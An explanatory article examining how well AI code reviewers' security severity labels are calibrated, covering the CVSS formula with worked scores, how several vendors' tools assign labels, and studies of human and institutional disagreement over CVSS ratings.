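# How well calibrated are AI code reviewers' severity judgments?

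## What a severity rating is and how an AI reviewer gives one

An AI code reviewer uses a large language model to read source code, or a proposed change to it, and report flaws. When a flaw affects security, the report usually includes a severity rating of critical, high, medium or low. Security teams fix critical flaws first, get to medium ones when they have time, and leave many low ones unfixed. A team can also use a script to block any change with a serious rating. Even when the reviewer is right about the flaw, a rating that is too high can lead an engineer to spend the day on a minor bug, and one that is too low can let a serious bug ship.

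AI code reviewers take their severity labels from the system that the security industry has used for some twenty years to record and score flaws. Understanding that system makes it easier to see most of what can go wrong with an AI reviewer's rating.

### Vulnerabilities and the public record

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend, such as read private data, alter it or take a service down. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly recorded vulnerability its own identifier, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The MITRE corporation runs the programme with US government sponsorship. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, MITRE issues identifiers together with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), an international group of vendors and researchers. A CVE record must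 describe the type of flaw and name the product and its vendor, but it need not state the expected impact.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record. For years NIST's staff also aimed to add a severity score to each record, and the NVD became the place where people looked up how bad a flaw was. After submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that from April 15, 2026, it would add details only to priority records. These cover flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses, and a defined class of critical software. NIST also stopped routinely giving its own score where the CNA had already supplied one. Abdullahi (2026) reported in November that the year's CVE count had passed 100,000.

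So for many flaws the only public score now comes from the CNA, which can be the company that makes the product. A flaw that an AI reviewer catches before the code ships will normally get no CVE, so the reviewer's label may be the only rating it ever gets.

### The CVSS score

The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams. Analysts make several separate judgments about a flaw, picking each answer from a short list, and a fixed formula calculates the score from those answers. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight of these judgments, called the base metrics, and assigns a constant to nearly every answer.

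| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
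| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses into a component under separate security control | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
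| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can deny service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Analysts write the eight answers as a string of abbreviations called the CVSS vector, in which AV:N, for example, means that Attack Vector is Network. When Scope is Unchanged, the formula runs:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

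If Impact is zero, the score is zero. When Scope is Changed, the formula for Impact is different, the constants for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the total is also multiplied by 1.08. A score of 9.0 or above is rated critical, 7.0 up to 9.0 is high, 4.0 up to 7.0 is medium, and anything lower but above zero is low. A score of exactly zero is rated "none".

The formula's constants were fitted to expert opinion, not measured. A working group at FIRST took real vulnerabilities, wrote out their metrics and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. It then adjusted the formula, with help from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, until the scores fell in the right group or within half a point of it. A combination that the group considered high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, so the formula can put a flaw in the wrong band even when the analyst has made no mistake.

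### A score worked by hand

Take a vector with Attack Vector at Network, Attack Complexity at Low, no privileges or user interaction needed, Scope Unchanged and all three impact metrics at High. It describes about the worst attack possible within a single component. Anyone on the internet can carry it out at will, without an account or a user's help, and gain complete control over the data and the service.

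Each of the three impact metrics is High, so the bracket in the Impact line is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, and Impact is 6.42 times that, or 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, a critical score.

Now suppose the reviewer has one fact wrong. The vulnerable function parses a file that only someone already working on the machine can supply, so Attack Vector should be Local. Exploitability drops to 2.515, the sum to 8.388 and the score to 8.4, which is high. Or suppose instead that the function sits behind an administrator check in another file, so Privileges Required should be High. Exploitability is then 1.235, the sum is 7.108 and the score is 7.2, which is barely high.

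Changing one answer at a time in the same vector gives these results:

| Single change | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.8 | Critical |
| Attack Vector: Adjacent | 8.8 | High |
| Attack Vector: Local | 8.4 | High |
| Attack Vector: Physical | 6.8 | Medium |
| Attack Complexity: High | 8.1 | High |
| Privileges Required: Low | 8.8 | High |
| Privileges Required: High | 7.2 | High |
| User Interaction: Required | 8.8 | High |
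| Any one impact metric: None | 9.1 | Critical |

Each change to how an attacker reaches the flaw takes it out of the critical band, while removing a whole category of harm leaves it there. This matters for AI reviewers in particular because the flawed lines often don't show how an attacker could reach them. A buffer overflow is visible in the function that contains it, but whether a stranger can reach that function depends on routing, login checks and configuration that may be in other files or outside the repository.

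An analyst can also get the impact wrong by misjudging how far an attack would go. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) describes a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The correct score is 7.5, with High impact for confidentiality and None for integrity and availability. The analyst does not know whether there is anywhere to log in with the stolen password, so the impact stops at the leak. An analyst who assumes that the attacker logs in and takes over would mark all three impacts High and arrive at 9.8. In a companion case, a user with an ordinary account on the machine obtains the same password. FIRST counts the takeover in this case because the attacker has a place to log in, and the score is 7.8. The rule is to stop at an outcome that the analyst is confident the attacker can reach. Trained people apply this rule differently, and language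 models probably do too.

CVSS also leans towards the worst case by design. The base score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments where the software runs, and an attacker who already knows the target's weaknesses. When a vendor withholds details, NVD staff fill the gaps with the worst plausible answers. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a published vulnerability with no details gets 10.0, so some very high public scores reflect missing information more than known danger.

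CVSS version 4.0 has been available since November 1, 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023). It dropped the Scope metric, which had forced analysts to decide where one security boundary ended and another began. Analysts now rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on any systems beyond it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists a new base metric for attack requirements and a split of user interaction into passive and active. The score ranges of the bands did not change, but the same flaw can score differently under the two versions, so any comparison of ratings has to use a single version.

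### Severity, risk and confidence

Severity is how bad the technical consequences would be if someone exploited the flaw. Risk also includes how likely exploitation is and what is at stake for the organisation running the software. A flaw rated 9.8 on a test server that holds no data and has no outside connection may deserve less attention than one rated 6.5 in a payment system.

NIST says plainly that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST rewrote parts of the version 3.1 documents to make the same point, after concerns that people were using base scores where they needed a full risk assessment. CVSS has optional metrics for factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code is in circulation, and for the user's own environment, but most published scores leave them out. The base score overlaps with risk a little, since it counts ease of attack. But ease of attack is different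 from likelihood, because many flaws that would be easy to exploit never attract an attacker.

People treat the number as a decision anyway. The 2019 guide mentions the payment card industry's security standard, which required merchants to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher. For a merchant just above that line, one different answer in the vector could turn a fail into a pass.

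Severity is also distinct from confidence, which is the reviewer's degree of belief that the flaw exists. A reviewer can reasonably believe that a bug would be critical if real but probably isn't real. The CVSS base score doesn't account for confidence, because it assumes the flaw exists. Version 3.1 has an optional metric called Report Confidence, but its lowest setting only multiplies the score by 0.92. In the worked example, that lowers the score from 9.8 to 9.1, so a barely credible report would still be rated critical. Version 4.0 removed the metric.

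An AI reviewer therefore needs a separate field to express doubt, and some tools have one. According to AWS's documentation, code scan findings in AWS Security Agent, Amazon's automated security tester, show "Agent confidence" and "Severity" side by side. The confidence values in AWS's *FindingSummary* range from false positive through unconfirmed to high. Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated container and reports the outcome as a validation status. If the attempt fails, the finding is left "unvalidated" but may still be real, since the build may have broken.

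If a tool has no separate field for confidence, the severity label is the only place to record doubt about a finding. A low-confidence critical finding might then be labeled medium, and readers couldn't distinguish it from a high-confidence medium finding.

### How AI reviewers attach the label

The tools on sale in 2026 arrive at their ratings in quite different ways, even where the words on the labels are the same.

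One approach is to have the model judge the code against written definitions. Claude Security, Anthropic's vulnerability scanner, sorts findings into the four usual bands. Anthropic's *Claude Security* defines a medium finding as one with limited impact and one realistic precondition, such as a database injection flaw behind a login that exposes a few non-sensitive fields. Its example of a low finding is a timing attack that needs network proximity and thousands of requests. The definitions are in prose, but these two examples fit the CVSS bands well. If they are translated into CVSS vectors in a natural way, the injection flaw scores 4.3 (medium) and the timing attack scores 3.1 (low). The weak point is that the model has to judge whether a precondition is realistic from whatever code it has seen.

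Other tools base the label on CVSS. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that also reviews code, assigns a severity to each detector, meaning the check that raises an issue. AWS's *Code issue severity in Amazon Q Developer code reviews*, as of spring 2026, explains that these severities are based on CVSS and gives a table that combines the access an attacker gains with the effort needed to gain it. Every finding from one detector gets the same label, so the ratings are very consistent but don't account for whether a particular instance is behind a login.

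The page also shows that a tool "based on CVSS" may follow it only loosely. Its table rates crashing a system over the internet as medium, but the CVSS formula gives a score of 7.5, which is high, to a remote attack that takes a service down completely. The page is also inconsistent about flaws that let an attacker take full control of a system over the internet with a high level of effort. The table rates them critical, but the written definitions further down put control "with high effort" under high.

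A full vector is easier to check than a bare "critical", because a developer who disagrees can point to the metric value they think is wrong without first having to guess what the reviewer assumed. AWS Security Agent breaks down the CVSS metrics behind the severity of findings from its penetration tests, in which it attacks a running system, according to AWS's *Severity and CVSS*.

Some reviewers use their own labels. Anthropic's Code Review, which comments on proposed changes in GitHub, has three: "Important" means a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was there before the change. "Pre-existing" doesn't indicate severity, so a catastrophic flaw and a trivial one can carry the same tag. Customers can also rewrite the definitions in a file called REVIEW.md. Anthropic suggests that a prototype might want a much narrower meaning of "Important"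 than production code, and that a team could use the file to escalate breaches of its own coding rules. This is sensible for customers, but it means that "Important" may have very different meanings in two repositories and doesn't translate into a CVSS band in either.

Codex Security takes the most account of local context. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it first builds a threat model of the repository, a short account of what the software does, where outsiders can reach it and which parts are sensitive. Users can edit the threat model as their architecture or business changes, and OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* explains that these edits affect how later scans prioritise findings. The tool can also update the threat model when a user changes a finding's criticality. The resulting rating is closer to risk than to CVSS severity, so two companies with identical code could correctly get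 different ratings. Comparing these ratings with public CVSS scores would count some of those legitimate differences as mistakes.

Vendors sometimes cite label counts as evidence of quality. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) over 30 days, and took the small share of commits with critical issues as a sign that the tool keeps noise down. The figures show that the tool rarely applies the critical label, but not how many of the 792 findings deserved it.

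### What calibration means for a severity label

Calibration is a term from forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. The test is attractive because it doesn't require a second opinion. Once the outcomes of many predictions are known, anyone can count how many of the events happened.

An AI reviewer's confidence field could be tested in nearly the same way. If a vendor attached a number to "high confidence", users could compare it with the share of those reported flaws that investigation found to be real. Severity is harder to test because "critical" is not a probability and no later event can confirm it. Most flaws are never attacked, and one that goes unexploited for ten years may still have been critical. Even a real attack shows only what one intruder did on one system, while the label describes what an attacker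 could do.

Vendors also use "calibration" more loosely. Anthropic writes that the "default calibration" of Code Review targets production code, referring to how serious an issue must be to be rated "Important". We can use three questions in place of the forecaster's test to judge whether to trust severity labels.

An AI reviewer's severity labels can be checked against a reference rating, which is one that somebody else gave the same flaw, such as the project's maintainer, an outside security firm or a CNA. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software lists the severities from Claude, the reviewing firm and the maintainer separately, so they can be compared. The reference is a human judgment and can be wrong, so disagreement alone does not show which rating is mistaken.

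A reviewer's severity labels can be consistently too high or too low, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Suppose maintainers rated a hundred findings low, medium or high, and a reviewer rated every one exactly one band higher. It never agrees with the maintainers, yet its labels are very useful, because anyone who knows about the bias can move each label down a band and recover the right answer. A second reviewer matches the maintainers on 60 findings and misses by one band on the other 40, half of them too high and half too low. Accuracy alone would rank the second reviewer well ahead, but although it has no overall bias, there is no simple way to correct its errors.

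An AI reviewer may not use "critical" consistently. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so it might rate a flaw critical one day and high the next even though the code hasn't changed. The meaning of a rating can also vary between kinds of flaw, if the reviewer is strict about memory errors and lenient about missing login checks, or between versions of the underlying model. A reviewer that overrates one class of bug and underrates another may show no bias on average, but a team whose code contains mostly one of those classes would still get bad advice.

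## How far human experts agree on severity

A reference rating depends partly on who gave it. If experienced analysts often put the same flaw in different severity bands, an AI reviewer that disagrees with one analyst may be no less reliable than a second analyst. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, give the most detailed measurements of this disagreement. They surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and asked some of them to score the same flaws again nine months later.

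### How the survey worked

In June 2020, the researchers asked three experienced analysts which judgments cause arguments. Another 18 analysts scored ten trial flaws that autumn. Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope caused problems for some very common kinds of flaw, so the main survey, run the following winter with CVSS version 3.1, concentrated on those three metrics. The median participant had used CVSS for five years, and half called themselves advanced or expert in version 3.1.

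The team randomly divided the participants into groups of 97 and 99 and gave each group four short descriptions of real flaws. The first group scored two cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The reflected flaw requires the victim to click a link containing the script, while the stored flaw lets the attacker save the script on the site, where it runs for everyone who opens the page. This group also scored an SQL injection flaw, which lets someone with an administrator's login run their own database commands, and a server that reveals its version number.

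The second group scored two memory errors that a crafted PDF can trigger, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Google Chrome. The third item was a set of banking apps that don't check a server's certificate, so an attacker can intercept their traffic. The fourth was a router that leaves out the HTTPOnly flag, a setting that stops scripts from reading a login cookie.

Participants filled in all eight base metrics, but the researchers graded only the disputed ones, taking the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's official examples. They did not grade answers for the version number or the missing flag, because neither does any damage without a second flaw.

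### Where the raters split

The table combines the paper's agreement figures with the counts that the team released as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*.

| Metric | Flaw | Answers | Correct answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reflected scripting | Unchanged 59, Changed 38 | Changed | 0.04 |
| Scope | Stored scripting | Unchanged 59, Changed 38 | Changed | 0.04 |
| Scope | SQL injection | Unchanged 63, Changed 34 | Unchanged | 0.08 |
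| Scope | Acrobat | Unchanged 60, Changed 39 | Unchanged | 0.04 |
| Scope | Chrome | Unchanged 62, Changed 37 | Unchanged | 0.05 |
| User Interaction | Reflected scripting | Required 73, None 24 | Required | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Stored scripting | Required 57, None 40 | Required | 0.02 |
| Attack Vector | Chrome | Network 70, Local 29 | Network | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Acrobat | Local 59, Network 39, Physical 1 | Local | 0.21 |
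| Attack Vector | Banking apps | Network 66, Adjacent 29, Local 4 | Network | 0.75 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that would result if every answer were equally likely:

- Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance if every answer were equally likely)

A value of 1 means everyone agreed, and 0 means the answers were as scattered as random ones. For Scope in the Chrome flaw, counting Unchanged as 0 and Changed as 1 gives an observed variance of 0.2364. Random answers would give 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.2364 ÷ 0.25, or 0.054. The researchers call anything up to 0.20 very poor, and their "moderate" range starts at 0.61. A question with two options reaches 0.61 when about 89% of people give the same answer.

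Participants' Scope answers barely depended on the flaw. 39% chose Changed for the two scripting flaws, where it is correct, and between 35% and 39% chose it for the other three, where it is wrong. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". The first group's marked questions all had two options, so guessing would have got half of them right. The group got 55% right.

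A wrong answer on Scope can change a flaw's severity rating. If every other answer stays as published, switching Scope to Changed raises the SQL injection flaw from 7.2 to 9.1 and the Chrome flaw from 8.8 to 9.6, moving both from high to critical.

The Attack Vector answers show how two careful people can score the same facts differently. In both PDF flaws, the malicious file usually arrives over the internet and does its damage on the victim's machine. FIRST's examples score the Chrome flaw as Network and the Acrobat flaw as Local, because Acrobat opens a document after something else has delivered it. This guidance is split across two documents, one of which also recommends Network when the victim could load the file either over a network or locally. On User Interaction, some participants reasoned that stored cross-site scripting needs no help from the victim because the script runs for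 anyone who visits the page, but FIRST counts the visit as interaction.

The coefficient of 0.75 for the banking apps overstates the agreement. Finn's coefficient treats answers as evenly spaced, so a split between Network and Adjacent counts as half as wide as one between Network and Local. In the CVSS formula, Adjacent is about three quarters of the way from Network to Local. A third of the participants chose something other than Network, slightly more than for Chrome.

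### What the splits do to the band

Each flaw already had a public score, from the NVD or from FIRST's examples. The released counts show how many participants' scores fell in the same band as the public score.

| Flaw | Public score | Lower band | Same band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected scripting | 6.1, medium | 6 | 49 | 42 |
| Stored scripting | 5.4, medium | 4 | 44 | 49 |
| SQL injection | 7.2, high | 25 | 52 | 20 |
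| Server version revealed | 5.3, medium | 15 | 68 | 14 |
| Acrobat | 7.8, high | 27 | 65 | 7 |
| Chrome | 8.8, high | 26 | 64 | 9 |
| Banking apps | 7.4, high | 48 | 41 | 10 |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 6.1, medium | 25 | 46 | 28 |

Of the 784 ratings, 429 (55%) matched the public band, 179 were higher and 176 were lower. Errors in the two directions were nearly balanced overall, but participants usually erred upward on medium-severity flaws and downward on high-severity ones.

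Participants agreed with one another even less than they agreed with the public score. Two people picked at random from the same group would put a flaw in the same band about 41% of the time, averaged over the eight flaws. This rate ranges from 32% for the missing HTTPOnly flag to 51% for the revealed version number.

For stored cross-site scripting, User Interaction, the metric the researchers set out to study, explains little of the disagreement about the severity band. Changing it from Required to None raises the public score from 5.4 to 6.4, which is still medium. The impact metrics matter much more. The NVD rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as Low, but about half of the participants rated each of them High. Raising only those two ratings to High gives a score of 8.7, which is in the high band.

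Participants' ratings of the missing HTTPOnly flag covered all five bands, from none to critical. The researchers argue that a weakness causing no damage by itself should score zero, but only seven of 99 participants scored the missing flag that way, and the NVD's score is 6.1. For the revealed version number, one participant chose Physical as the attack vector to bring the score down to what felt right. So some analysts choose a band first and then pick metric values to justify it, which means those values can't be assumed to show what the analyst thought about each metric.

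### The same person nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants took a second survey. Each scored four flaws: two they had scored before and two from the other group, included as distractors. The paper reports that 68% of them changed their severity rating, meaning that they put at least one of the two repeated flaws in a different severity band.

The paper's breakdown gives a better figure. Of 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) landed in a different band, 27 higher and 24 lower. At that rate, about 68% of people who rated two flaws twice would change at least one rating, which is consistent with the headline figure. If they had rated four flaws twice, the headline figure would have been about 90%.

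The near-even split between higher and lower ratings suggests that people's answers varied without becoming stricter or more lenient overall. The researchers chose stored scripting and Acrobat for the repeat because participants had disagreed about them more than about reflected scripting and Chrome, so the rate is probably higher than normal. The other two repeated cases were the missing flag and the revealed version number, and it is doubtful that CVSS applies to either. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between two analysts would also appear if one analyst rated the same vulnerability twice.

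### Who gets it right

Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not get more of the marked answers right, and neither did those who rated their own knowledge of the documentation more highly. People who said they consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did about 0.4 of a standard deviation better than people who didn't. The strongest predictor of accuracy was how well a participant did on a short quiz about seven cases that the documentation settles. FIRST's training course showed no effect, but only 12 participants had taken the one for version 3.1, so that result means little.

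The quiz answers show that people often don't follow the scoring rules. The base score is supposed to assume the reasonable worst case, but 121 of the 196 said they usually rate impact for a realistic scenario, and only 65 said they use the worst case. A majority counted the availability of data under Availability, which covers only whether the service runs. Only 29 people gave the documented answer of High for Privileges Required when an attacker can do moderate damage with an ordinary account and serious damage with an administrator's. About 30% had never opened the documentation.

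Together, the factors explained only about 12% of the variation in people's scores. The study was a survey, so it can't show that giving analysts the documents would make them more accurate, since careful people may be more likely to read them.

An earlier experiment found that security knowledge helps, with limits. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. The professionals had a median of six years in the field, but none of the participants had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory talk, each participant had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from brief descriptions. The researchers compared these scores with those of FIRST's expert group, leaving out Scope because even the designers of CVSS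 had trouble identifying its correct value.

On some metrics, between 30% and 60% of the answers were wrong, depending on the group. Most of these were off by one step, such as Low where the experts had High, but one step can change the severity band. Security professionals and security students both did clearly better than the computer science students on Attack Complexity and on all three impact metrics. The professionals were no more accurate than the security students except on User Interaction, where their odds of a mistake were about 60% lower. Allodi and colleagues suggest that professionals have seen enough phishing to recognise when an attack depends on somebody clicking.

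The two studies seem to disagree about experience, but the conflict is small. Among the professionals in the experiment, each additional year of security work was associated with fewer errors on User Interaction and Privileges Required, but had no clear effect on the other five metrics. Knowledge of attack techniques helped with Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. These results are based on only a dozen or so people who filled in a questionnaire about their background. Wunder and colleagues had a much larger sample and asked about years of using CVSS, a narrower kind of experience. I give the larger study more weight, but neither study supports trusting a rating just because an experienced person gave it.

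### Whether disputed cases exaggerate the disagreement

The 2024 survey targeted kinds of flaw that people argue about, so it doesn't show how often analysts disagree about an ordinary flaw. Its 55% figure probably understates how often analysts agree with public scores in general.

Disagreement also extends beyond the three metrics they chose. The next table uses the counts for all eight metrics. The middle column is the share of participants who gave the most common answer, averaged over the eight flaws. The last column comes from *CVSS – Follow-up Survey*, in which the 59 returning participants said which metrics often lead to problems and discussions.

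| Metric | Share giving the most popular answer | Said it often causes problems (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges Required | 84% | 14 |
| Attack Vector | 82% | 18 |
| Attack Complexity | 73% | 29 |
| User Interaction | 72% | 16 |
| Integrity | 70% | 29 |
| Availability | 69% | 32 |
| Scope | 69% | 39 |
| Confidentiality | 68% | 30 |

Scope divides people, as its reputation suggests. The impact metrics divide them about as much, but those metrics have three options to Scope's two, so a smaller share would probably choose the most common answer anyway. Attack Complexity drew more complaints than Attack Vector or User Interaction, and it split participants almost evenly for Acrobat, 51 to 48.

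A separate reason the researchers left these metrics out of their main analysis is that the answers depend on context a short description can't supply. Participants made 67 comments about missing context for the impact metrics and only nine for Scope. Some of the disagreement about impact therefore comes from guessing at missing facts, and an analyst with access to the code and the running system could settle part of it. An AI reviewer that reads the whole repository has more context than these participants had, but it may have just as little information about where the software runs or what data it holds.

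The median participant said that three people usually take part in a real assessment, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Group ratings may well be more stable than individual ones, but the survey tested only individual ratings.

According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 participants each score ten flaws from the NVD, three given to everyone and seven chosen at random, using CVSS version 2. Their severity ratings differed from the NVD's in 38% of the evaluations, compared with 45% for the hand-picked flaws in the 2024 study. The comparison is rough because the NVD sorted version 2 scores into only three bands, which makes chance matches more likely. Even so, this much disagreement over mostly random flaws suggests that it doesn't come only from choosing awkward cases.

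A single disagreement between an AI reviewer and one human rater is therefore weak evidence that the AI is wrong. If the AI rates severity consistently higher or consistently lower than humans across many findings, that is much harder to explain by ordinary disagreement among raters. Public severity scores are an imperfect reference too, since institutions also disagree with one another. Whether it is good enough for an AI reviewer to match the level of agreement among humans is a separate question.

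### Agreement under CVSS 4.0

Version 4.0 addresses two of the disputes. It drops Scope, and its "passive" category of user interaction fits stored scripting, where the victim only has to visit a page. But analysts still have to separate harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems, so they may still disagree about some of what Scope covered. They also still have to judge how bad the impact is, which was what changed the stored scripting flaw's severity band.

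There is little evidence on whether people now agree more. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a large comparison of scores from different institutions, still uses CVSS version 3.1. Conference Intel's *Ask Not Whether CVSSv3.1 and v4 Scores are Inconsistent*, a summary of a 2025 talk by two researchers from VU Amsterdam, reports that version 4.0 introduced new variability, but it gives no figures for agreement between raters.

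*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, reports the most encouraging numbers. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to the protocol on the 11 base metrics of version 4.0 and ten additional factors, and the researchers calculated severity bands from those answers. Two raters' answers put the same threat in the same band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). The comparable figure from the 2024 survey above is 41%.

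I wouldn't attribute that difference to version 4.0. The raters in *Beyond the Mandate* worked through two practice examples first and shared a rubric for a single system, while the 2024 participants scored unrelated products using the habits they brought from work. The bands also depended on the ten additional factors, so the result doesn't measure agreement on CVSS alone. Exact agreement isn't corrected for chance, so it can be high simply because most of the threats belong in one band. A fair test would have the same people score the same flaws under both versions.

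## Choosing the rating to compare an AI reviewer with

Whether an AI reviewer appears to rate severity too high or too low can depend on whose rating it is compared with. In late 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored a flaw in curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, at 9.1 (critical). The curl project's security team had rated it low. An AI reviewer that rated it high would have been one band too low by CISA's rating and two bands too high by curl's. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the episode in *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025).

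There are five main candidates for the comparison. NVD analysts apply the same rules to products of every kind, but they usually see only the public record. A CNA that makes the product can also see its internal test results. Maintainers know the code best, but they have to answer the worried emails that follow a high rating. A hired analyst can spend days on one flaw and build the attack, but few budgets would cover that for hundreds of flaws. Records of real attacks don't depend on anyone's opinion of severity, but they show which flaws were attacked, not how severe the flaws are.

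### How often the NVD and CNAs disagree

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Siqi Zhang, Fabio Massacci and Mengyuan Zhang compare the NVD with every CNA that had published CVSS 3.1 scores by January 2025. For each of the 44,180 CVEs that both the NVD and a CNA had scored, they counted how many of the eight base metrics differed. The median was at least one for 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), which means that at least half of the CVEs each of these CNAs shared with the NVD differed in at least one metric. The overall scores also differed for 26,931 of the 43,997 CVEs in the paper's statistical analysis (61%).

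The rate varies widely between CNAs. Oracle and the NVD both scored 335 of the same flaws on eight metrics and differed on only five individual answers. VulDB, an independent vulnerability database, typically differs from the NVD on three of the eight metrics. The next table shows the paper's combined counts for the 20 largest CNAs, which cover 33,831 flaws, first with VulDB and then without it, because VulDB accounts for so much of the disagreement.

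| Metric | Share of flaws where the answers differ | Without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5% | 5% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% | 12% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 13% |
| User Interaction | 10% | 11% |
| Scope | 14% | 12% |
| Confidentiality | 26% | 17% |
| Integrity | 22% | 17% |
| Availability | 23% | 17% |

The paper names Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impact metrics as the main problem metrics. By simple counts, Privileges Required belongs on that list too. This is a little surprising, because individual raters in the 2024 survey agreed on Privileges Required more than on any other metric. But those raters all read the same description, while a CNA often knows what kind of account the attacker needs and doesn't write it down.

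Some organisations' own ratings are also inconsistent. The researchers looked for groups of CVEs with identical descriptions. Microsoft had 291 such groups, and in 207 of them it had given at least two different vectors. CVEs with identical descriptions can still differ, so the researchers then required the type of weakness and the affected product to match too. That left 159 groups. Microsoft's vectors conflicted in 75 of them, and the NVD's in 62. Cisco was much more consistent, with conflicts in four of 41 groups, against nine for the NVD.

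An automated tool can learn one source's scoring habits without anyone noticing. The researchers rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts CVSS answers from a flaw's description, and tested it separately against each CNA's scores. For Wordfence, a CNA that differs from the NVD on User Interaction in 957 of 2,132 flaws, accuracy on that metric fell by about 40% relative to the model's published figure. Accuracy fell because the model's answers were compared with a different source's scores, not because it had become worse at reading descriptions.

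### Why they disagree

To find out why the scores differ, the team sent examples to the NVD and six CNAs, then discussed the answers with seven more experts from the FIRST working group that maintains CVSS. They arrived at eight causes:

- Both scores can be right. A Linux distributor that switches on an extra protection by default may correctly rate a flaw lower than the original project does.
- Two flaws with the same description can differ in weakness type or affected product.
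- CNAs tend to explain unusual answers and skip ordinary ones, so outsiders may learn why Attack Complexity is High but not why it is Low.
- Someone submits wrong or incomplete data to the CVE system.
- The description is too thin to justify a particular answer.
- The CNA has information, such as working attack code, that the NVD never sees.
- One flaw allows several attacks, and organisations pick different ones to score.
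- The CVSS specification is itself ambiguous.

Thin descriptions and unequal information each appear in five of the paper's 12 worked examples, more than any other cause. The researchers chose those examples as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all disagreement is legitimate. But the examples do show that the correct rating sometimes differs from the NVD's.

One of the 12, a flaw in runC disclosed in 2019, shows how much a hired analyst can add. runC is a program that starts containers (isolated compartments for running software) on Linux. The NVD and Canonical, which maintains the Ubuntu version of Linux, gave the flaw a vector that scores 8.6. Red Hat's vector scores 7.7 and SUSE's 7.5. Two analysts who had built the attack said that the attacker needs full administrator rights inside the container, so Privileges Required should be High, which none of the four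 organisations had chosen. The analysts' vector also scores 7.7, but Red Hat had reached that score by assuming a difficult attack that needs no privileges. All five ratings are in the High band, so a comparison of bands would show perfect agreement even though the raters disagreed about how the attack works.

### Which source scores higher

Maintainers often complain that the NVD's scores are too high. The evidence supports them on average, with a lot of exceptions.

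According to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, vendors that disagree with the NVD tend to score about 1.2 points higher than it does. The paper's own regression doesn't support that reading. The 1.2 points is the gap between vendors and other CNAs, and the model's baseline for all CNAs is 1.477 points below the NVD:

- Predicted gap for a vendor = −1.477 + 1.187 = −0.29

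Vendors therefore end up slightly below the NVD. The same sum for each kind of CNA, including the terms for a CNA that publishes first, gives these results:

| Type of CNA | Predicted CNA score minus NVD score |
|---|---|
| Vendor | −0.3 |
| Computer emergency response team | −0.3 |
| Bug bounty provider | −1.2 |
| Hosted service | −1.5 |
| Open source | −1.8 |
| Researcher | −1.8 |

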